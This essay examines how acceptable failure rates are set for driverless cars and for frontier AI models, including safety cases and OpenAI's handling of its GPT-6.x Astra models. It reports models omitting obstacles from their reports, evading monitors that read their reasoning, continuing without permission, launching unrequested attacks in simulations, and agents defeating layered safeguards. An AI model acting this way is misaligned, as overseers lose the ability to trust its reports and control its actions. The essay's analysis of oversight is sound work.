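OpenAI does publish thresholds for capability. According to Zvi, it classes GPT-6.2 Astra, which it has since released, as Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement. These categories describe what a model can do, not how often it exceeds its instructions. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of its conduct. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Without a failure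 rate and a threshold for GPT-6.1 Astra, an outsider can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met a standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed or whether OpenAI applied a different standard.

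## How an acceptable rate is set: surveys, law and safety standards

OpenAI could not have determined what failure rate to accept by testing GPT-6.1 Astra. Regulators and engineers set such thresholds using several rules, and an agent that passes under one can fail under another.

### Five rules applied to one fleet

A hypothetical fleet of driverless taxis drives a billion miles a year in a city of a million people and kills four residents a year. Human drivers would kill ten people over the same distance. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the fleet drives for 40 million hours a year. The example assumes that everyone knows these rates exactly, to keep the rules for setting an acceptable rate separate from the statistics of estimating the actual one.

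If the taxis only have to be no worse than human drivers overall, they pass, because they would kill four people and human drivers would kill ten. But the regulator could instead compare them with sober, attentive drivers, and if those drivers would kill only three people, the taxis would fail.

A regulator can instead require the taxis to be safer than the average driver by a set factor. They are 2.5 times as safe, so they pass if the factor is two and fail if it is four. A factor above one leaves room for errors in the estimated human crash rate, and it may make people more willing to give up control. Crash data can't determine how large the factor should be.

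Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is an absolute rate that came from a fairly rough calculation. Aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Certification guidance then assumed that an aircraft had 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that rate, so the limit applies to each type of failure separately. Our taxis kill one person per ten million hours. That is 100 times the limit if one type of failure causes all the deaths, but if 100 equally common types cause them, each type is at the limit. Whether the taxis meet the limit therefore depends on how finely someone divides the failures into types.

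British safety law requires operators to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts have taken this to mean that an operator must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose extra sensors would prevent one of the four deaths each year and cost £3 million a year. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the cost is 1.5 times the benefit, which is hardly grossly disproportionate, so the taxis don't meet the legal standard until the operator fits the sensors. If the sensors cost £50 million a year, the taxis would probably meet it without them.

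The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, adds numerical limits to this rule. It generally treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. The taxis' average risk of four in a million falls between these limits, so the argument about sensors applies.

The last rule compares expected benefit with expected harm. If every taxi mile replaces a mile of human driving, the fleet saves a net six lives a year. But some passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home. If they account for 70% of taxi miles and would have faced almost no risk, the fleet prevents three deaths a year and causes four. It is still safer per mile than human drivers, but one more person dies each year than would without it. An evaluator could then approve the fleet only by judging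 that the benefit of the extra journeys outweighs that death.

| Rule | Verdict | What would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than humans | Pass | Comparing the taxis with careful drivers |
| Four times as safe as humans | Fail | A factor of two |
| One catastrophic failure per billion hours | Fail | Counting 100 types of failure separately |
| Reduced as far as reasonably practicable | Fail until the operator fits the sensors | Sensors that cost £50 million a year |
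| Expected benefit above expected harm | Pass | Only 30% of taxi miles replacing human driving |

### How safe people say they want the cars to be

A regulator who wants the public to choose the factor can study the risks people already take or ask them about new ones. The first approach, called revealed preference, assumes that society has already found a reasonable balance between the risks and benefits of its technologies. By that reasoning, a driverless car that was as safe as a human driver and at least as useful should be acceptable. When researchers ask people directly, most respondents seem to want the car to be safer than a human driver.

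Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people. According to Insurance Journal (2018), they were a convenience sample of residents of Tianjin, China, and about half rated the risks of human-driven cars while the rest rated those of self-driving ones. Respondents read statements such as "for every 10,000 persons per year, 1 person died in road traffic crashes" and chose between never accept, hard to accept, easy to accept and fully accept. The questionnaire never asked how many times safer a self-driving car should be. The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance and fitted a line for each type of car:

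$$A = a - b\,\log_{10} f$$

Here $A$ is the share of people who accept a risk and $f$ is how often the harm occurs. The researchers then compared the frequencies at which the two types of car were equally acceptable. Suppose acceptance falls by 20 percentage points for every tenfold increase in frequency, and is 13 points lower for self-driving cars at every frequency. A self-driving car must then be $10^{13/20} \approx 4.5$ times as safe to be equally acceptable. Because acceptance changes slowly with frequency, a moderate difference in people's answers can lead to a large difference in how safe the car must be.

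Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and also analysed the Chinese answers about milder harm. These are the average factors by which self-driving cars had to be safer:

| Harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

The survey results for deaths are summarised as a demand for cars four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. By Waymo's own figures, average drivers have about 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as its cars, which would meet the safety factor demanded for injuries in either country.

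Respondents said they would accept only risks far below those they already live with on the roads. Half of the Korean respondents would accept one death a year per 100,000 people from human driving, and 0.22 from self-driving. South Korea's actual rate was 8.5, which is eight times the rate they would accept from human driving and 38 times the rate they would accept from self-driving. In China, the actual rate was about 90 times what half of respondents would accept from human drivers and 376 times what they would accept from self-driving cars.

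Liu, Wang and Vincent attribute this gap to people's need for transport, which makes them tolerate more risk than they say they accept. They also warn that many people struggle with very small numbers. For both reasons, the absolute figures are a poor guide to what the public will tolerate. The ratio is probably more reliable, since both groups faced the same unfamiliar questions.

The researchers also tested the factor by asking students to imagine a taxi ride. Korean students rated the acceptability of the risk at 4.57 out of 10 with an average human driver and 4.01 with an equally safe self-driving taxi. They rated their willingness to ride at 6.12 with the human driver and 4.64 with the self-driving taxi. When the researchers told another 120 Koreans that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe, the ratings were higher, at 4.61 for acceptability and 5.58 for willingness, and neither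 differed significantly from the rating for the human driver. These results fit a factor of four or five, but the researchers didn't test a factor of two or three, which might also have closed the gap.

Distrust explained why students accepted less risk from the self-driving taxi, while negative feelings such as fear did not. If distrust is the reason, better information about the cars' record might lower the factor that people demand without the cars becoming any safer. None of the samples was representative, and the respondents had never ridden in a self-driving car. People who now pay for driverless rides show that they actually accept the risk, but this is evidence only about passengers, since pedestrians don't choose whether to be exposed to it.

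British research suggests that people may not think of safety in numerical terms at all. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation, describes six workshops in which participants gave moderate support to the standard of a "careful and competent" driver. Support increased when it was clear that this meant better than average. Participants mostly described this driver by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and seldom by crash statistics. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the standard and 39% opposed it, though people who answer consultations aren't a representative sample either.

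### The case for early deployment

Waiting until self-driving cars are four or five times as safe could lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of RAND compared releasing the cars when they are 10% better than average drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% better. Four to five times as safe means 75% to 80% better, so the standard the public chose in surveys is roughly the policy that Kalra and Groves argue against.

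Researchers modelled 500 scenarios for how autonomous vehicles might be introduced, adopted and improved. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that early release saved more lives in the short term in nearly all conditions. Over 30 years, delaying release never reduced deaths, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

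A simplified calculation shows how allowing imperfect driverless cars earlier can save lives. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes an American official as saying that 35,200 people died on the country's roads in one year. Suppose driverless cars do a tenth of the driving for ten years, while improving steadily from 10% to 90% better than humans. With human drivers, about 3,500 people a year would die in that share of the driving. The cars prevent half of these deaths on average, or 17,500 over the ten years. If a stricter regulator kept the cars off the roads for those ten years, those 17,500 people would die, even if the cars improved just as quickly without the experience. If the cars learn from driving in traffic, waiting would lead to even more deaths.

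Liu, Wang and Vincent object that people react more strongly to crashes involving self-driving cars, so early crashes could put them off the technology. In the same calculation, suppose that from the eleventh year the cars would do half of all driving and prevent 90% of the deaths on those miles, or about 15,750 a year. A backlash that delayed this by 13 months would cancel the benefit of early release. The argument for early release therefore depends heavily on a prediction about public opinion, which is much harder to model than crash rates. Kalra and Groves acknowledge that society isn't utilitarian.

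Verifying that the cars are 10% better would also be difficult. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used, the cars would have to drive about 51 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing a 10% reduction in deaths. A regulator would have to approve them on weaker evidence, and cars that seem slightly better than humans may actually be slightly worse. A larger improvement is easier to demonstrate, which is a reason to require one even if saving lives is all that matters.

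### Harm that a good average can hide

Koopman, a safety engineer, argues in a mailing list post that acceptable safety involves much more than the overall failure rate. The other factors he lists include risk transfer, negligent driving and behaviour that undermines trust.

Risk transfer means that some people become safer while others bear more risk. Suppose human drivers in our city kill eight car occupants and two pedestrians, while the taxis kill one occupant and three pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 60%, but pedestrian deaths rise by half. Pedestrians have fewer ways to avoid the risk than passengers, and they may get no benefit from the taxis. An operator could also shift risk onto poorer neighbourhoods by sending the cars through them to save time.

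Someone who cares only about the total would still approve the fleet, and saving six lives a year is a strong argument for doing so. But a regulator could instead approve it on condition that it drives more slowly near pedestrians, which might keep most of the benefit. Reporting deaths separately for each group of road users lets the regulator see where such a condition is needed.

Suppose one of the three pedestrians died because a taxi negligently drove through a red light. A court would not accept a clean record over the previous million miles as an excuse from a human driver. Treating a taxi more leniently would let a company use its best driving to excuse its worst. However, a regulator who permanently banned the fleet over one such death would give up the six lives it saves each year. It seems better to require the company to correct the fault, and to suspend the cars if the fault is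 dangerous enough.

Koopman also warns that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering baseline. They might count only crashes in which their car was more than 51% at fault, or compare easy driving with a human average that includes difficult driving. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warns that aggregate comparisons can hide differences, because how well people drive varies with experience, impairment and conditions.

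These disputes are partly about who decides. *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, 2023), a set of talk slides, calls the governance of deployment the most important ethical issue, in particular who decides what is safe enough and on what data. A developer knows its own system best, but it also has the most to gain from releasing it early.

### What the rules for driverless cars require

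Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims to ensure that authorised cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads are safer with them than without them. The second aim matters because a fleet can be safer per mile than human drivers and still increase the number of deaths, as in our example.

The act requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which guides the decision whether to authorise a car. The June 2026 draft, in *Automated vehicles*, sets the minimum at the level of a careful and competent driver, which the government considers higher than that of the average driver. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reports that the consultation closed on 9 September and that the final statement will go before Parliament in 2027.

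The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it. For some time, developers won't have enough British driving data to show statistically that they have met such a target. Crash rates differ between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Crash statistics would also arrive too late to inform the decision to authorise a car. These are good reasons not to rely on a number at authorisation, and the mileages that Kalra and Paddock calculated support them.

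The draft sets out ten principles for how the car should behave, including obeying traffic laws, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and staying within the conditions the developer designed it for. An examiner can test most of these before the car is released. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping. It would define a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

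The government expects cars that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers. This is plausible for common situations, but behaviour in a test is weak evidence about rare failures. If a car handles 3,000 junctions without running a red light, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of running them is still about one junction in 1,000. The act requires the government to monitor the whole fleet and report on it every year, so it can use crash rates to correct a mistaken approval, but only after some people have been hurt.

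Two of the draft principles address the objections above. One requires that cars not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. Another requires any comparison with human drivers to use unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding drivers in similar places and circumstances. If Britain adopts this wording, developers will find it hard to justify their cars by comparing them with the average driver.

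International rules take a similar approach. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Regulation 185 covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, and requires the systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must also show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and have their safety management audited. After release, they must keep monitoring and reporting the system's performance (UN News, 2026).

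According to a session report from GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* says the same of a companion UN document, which sets no single performance metric. Two countries could therefore apply the same principle and accept quite different crash rates.

Engineering standards don't set an acceptable failure rate either. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with dangers that arise when nothing has broken, for example when the software doesn't recognise a pedestrian in the image from a working camera. Most failures of a trained policy are of this kind. The standard requires developers to set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and to plan the testing needed to meet them, but developers choose the values. UL 4600, an American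 standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and continued measurement of whether the assumptions in that case hold in service.

Waymo also considers several kinds of evidence when deciding whether to release a new software version. According to its published approach, it looks at predicted collision risk, hardware faults, cybersecurity, traffic rules and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and senior staff then review the version and decide whether to approve it. Waymo publicly compares its crash record with human benchmarks but doesn't publish a single crash rate at which a version passes. Of these frameworks, only aviation's rule and the Health and Safety Executive's limits state an acceptable probability of harm.

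### How a safety case combines different kinds of evidence

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For our taxis, the main claim might be that they will kill at most five people per billion miles. A developer can't test this directly before release, so it divides the claim into smaller ones. Simulation might support a claim about the crash rate under normal conditions, and paired road trials might show how far the simulator can be trusted. Fault tests might show that a taxi stops safely when a sensor fails. Reviewers can then examine each smaller claim and whether together they support the main one.

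Doubts add up in such an argument. If it needs five separate claims to be true, and the developer has 95% confidence in each, there may be only 75% confidence that all five are true. The argument itself may also contain a mistake, such as a danger that nobody thought of. If $\delta$ is the probability of such a mistake, the expected failure rate is

$$p = (1-\delta)\,p_{\text{claimed}} + \delta\,p_{\text{if wrong}}$$

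Suppose a safety case supports a failure rate of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it is wrong and the true rate is one in 1,000. The expected rate is then about 11 in a million. Running more tests of the same kind would barely reduce it, because almost all of the risk comes from the chance that the safety case is wrong. If an independent reviewer reduced that chance to 0.1%, the expected rate would fall to about two in a million.

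Developers normally write their own safety cases, and they may look mainly for evidence that the system is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed the aircraft was already safe. A safety case is therefore more reliable if someone has tried hard to find fault with it.

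Anthropic has published outlines of safety cases for AI systems. Its researchers say a full safety case should ideally establish an upper limit on the probability that training or deploying a system causes a catastrophe. They don't set a target for that limit because it depends on information they don't yet have.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training", initial guidelines for reinforcement learning. OpenAI described safety cases as "an aspirational north star" (quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. The guidelines cover only training, so they don't set the conditions for releasing a model.

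Developers combine three kinds of safeguard. To make misbehaviour less common, they check the training tasks and adjust the graders to penalise cheating instead of rewarding it. Isolated test environments limit what a misbehaving agent can reach, and teams try to break out of them to find gaps. Live monitoring detects dangerous actions, alerts a person on call and can pause the run automatically. Developers also store records of what agents do that nobody can alter.

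If each safeguard fails once in 100 cases, independently of the others, all three fail together once in a million. But if one training run in 10,000 involves an agent that can defeat all three by the same method, the combined failure rate is about 100 times higher. A safety case that reported only the three separate rates would not show this. The Hugging Face attack is a good reason to test the safeguards together.

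The guidelines also recommend tracking whether a model recognises that it is being tested, with thresholds that block further progress. This is one of the few places where OpenAI's approach requires a number, but the coverage of the guidelines doesn't give one. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would welcome full implementation of the guidelines but doubts it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems.

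Zvi also wants every attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, there are about 100 attempts for each breach, so a developer that counted only breaches would take much longer to notice that attempts had doubled.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have relied on a comparison with the previous model. In the interview that Zvi quotes, OpenAI's head of safety systems said that GPT-6.1 Astra performed worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done and more likely to continue without permission. "No worse than the last version" is an easy rule to apply because a developer can run both models through the same tests, but it allows whatever failure rate the last version had. A model could match GPT-6 Astra and still complete unrequested attacks in 29.2% of AISI's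 simulated runs.

OpenAI has since extended its process beyond training. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. An internal advisory group assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The company's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An acceptance threshold also needs a limit on the probability of such harm.

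On 30 November, OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI systems may surpass human capabilities before developers have shown that their safeguards are sufficient. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. It would use perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts text, and other evaluations to compare models. Perplexity can show how capable a model is, but developers would still have to agree what share of its dangerous actions a monitor may miss.
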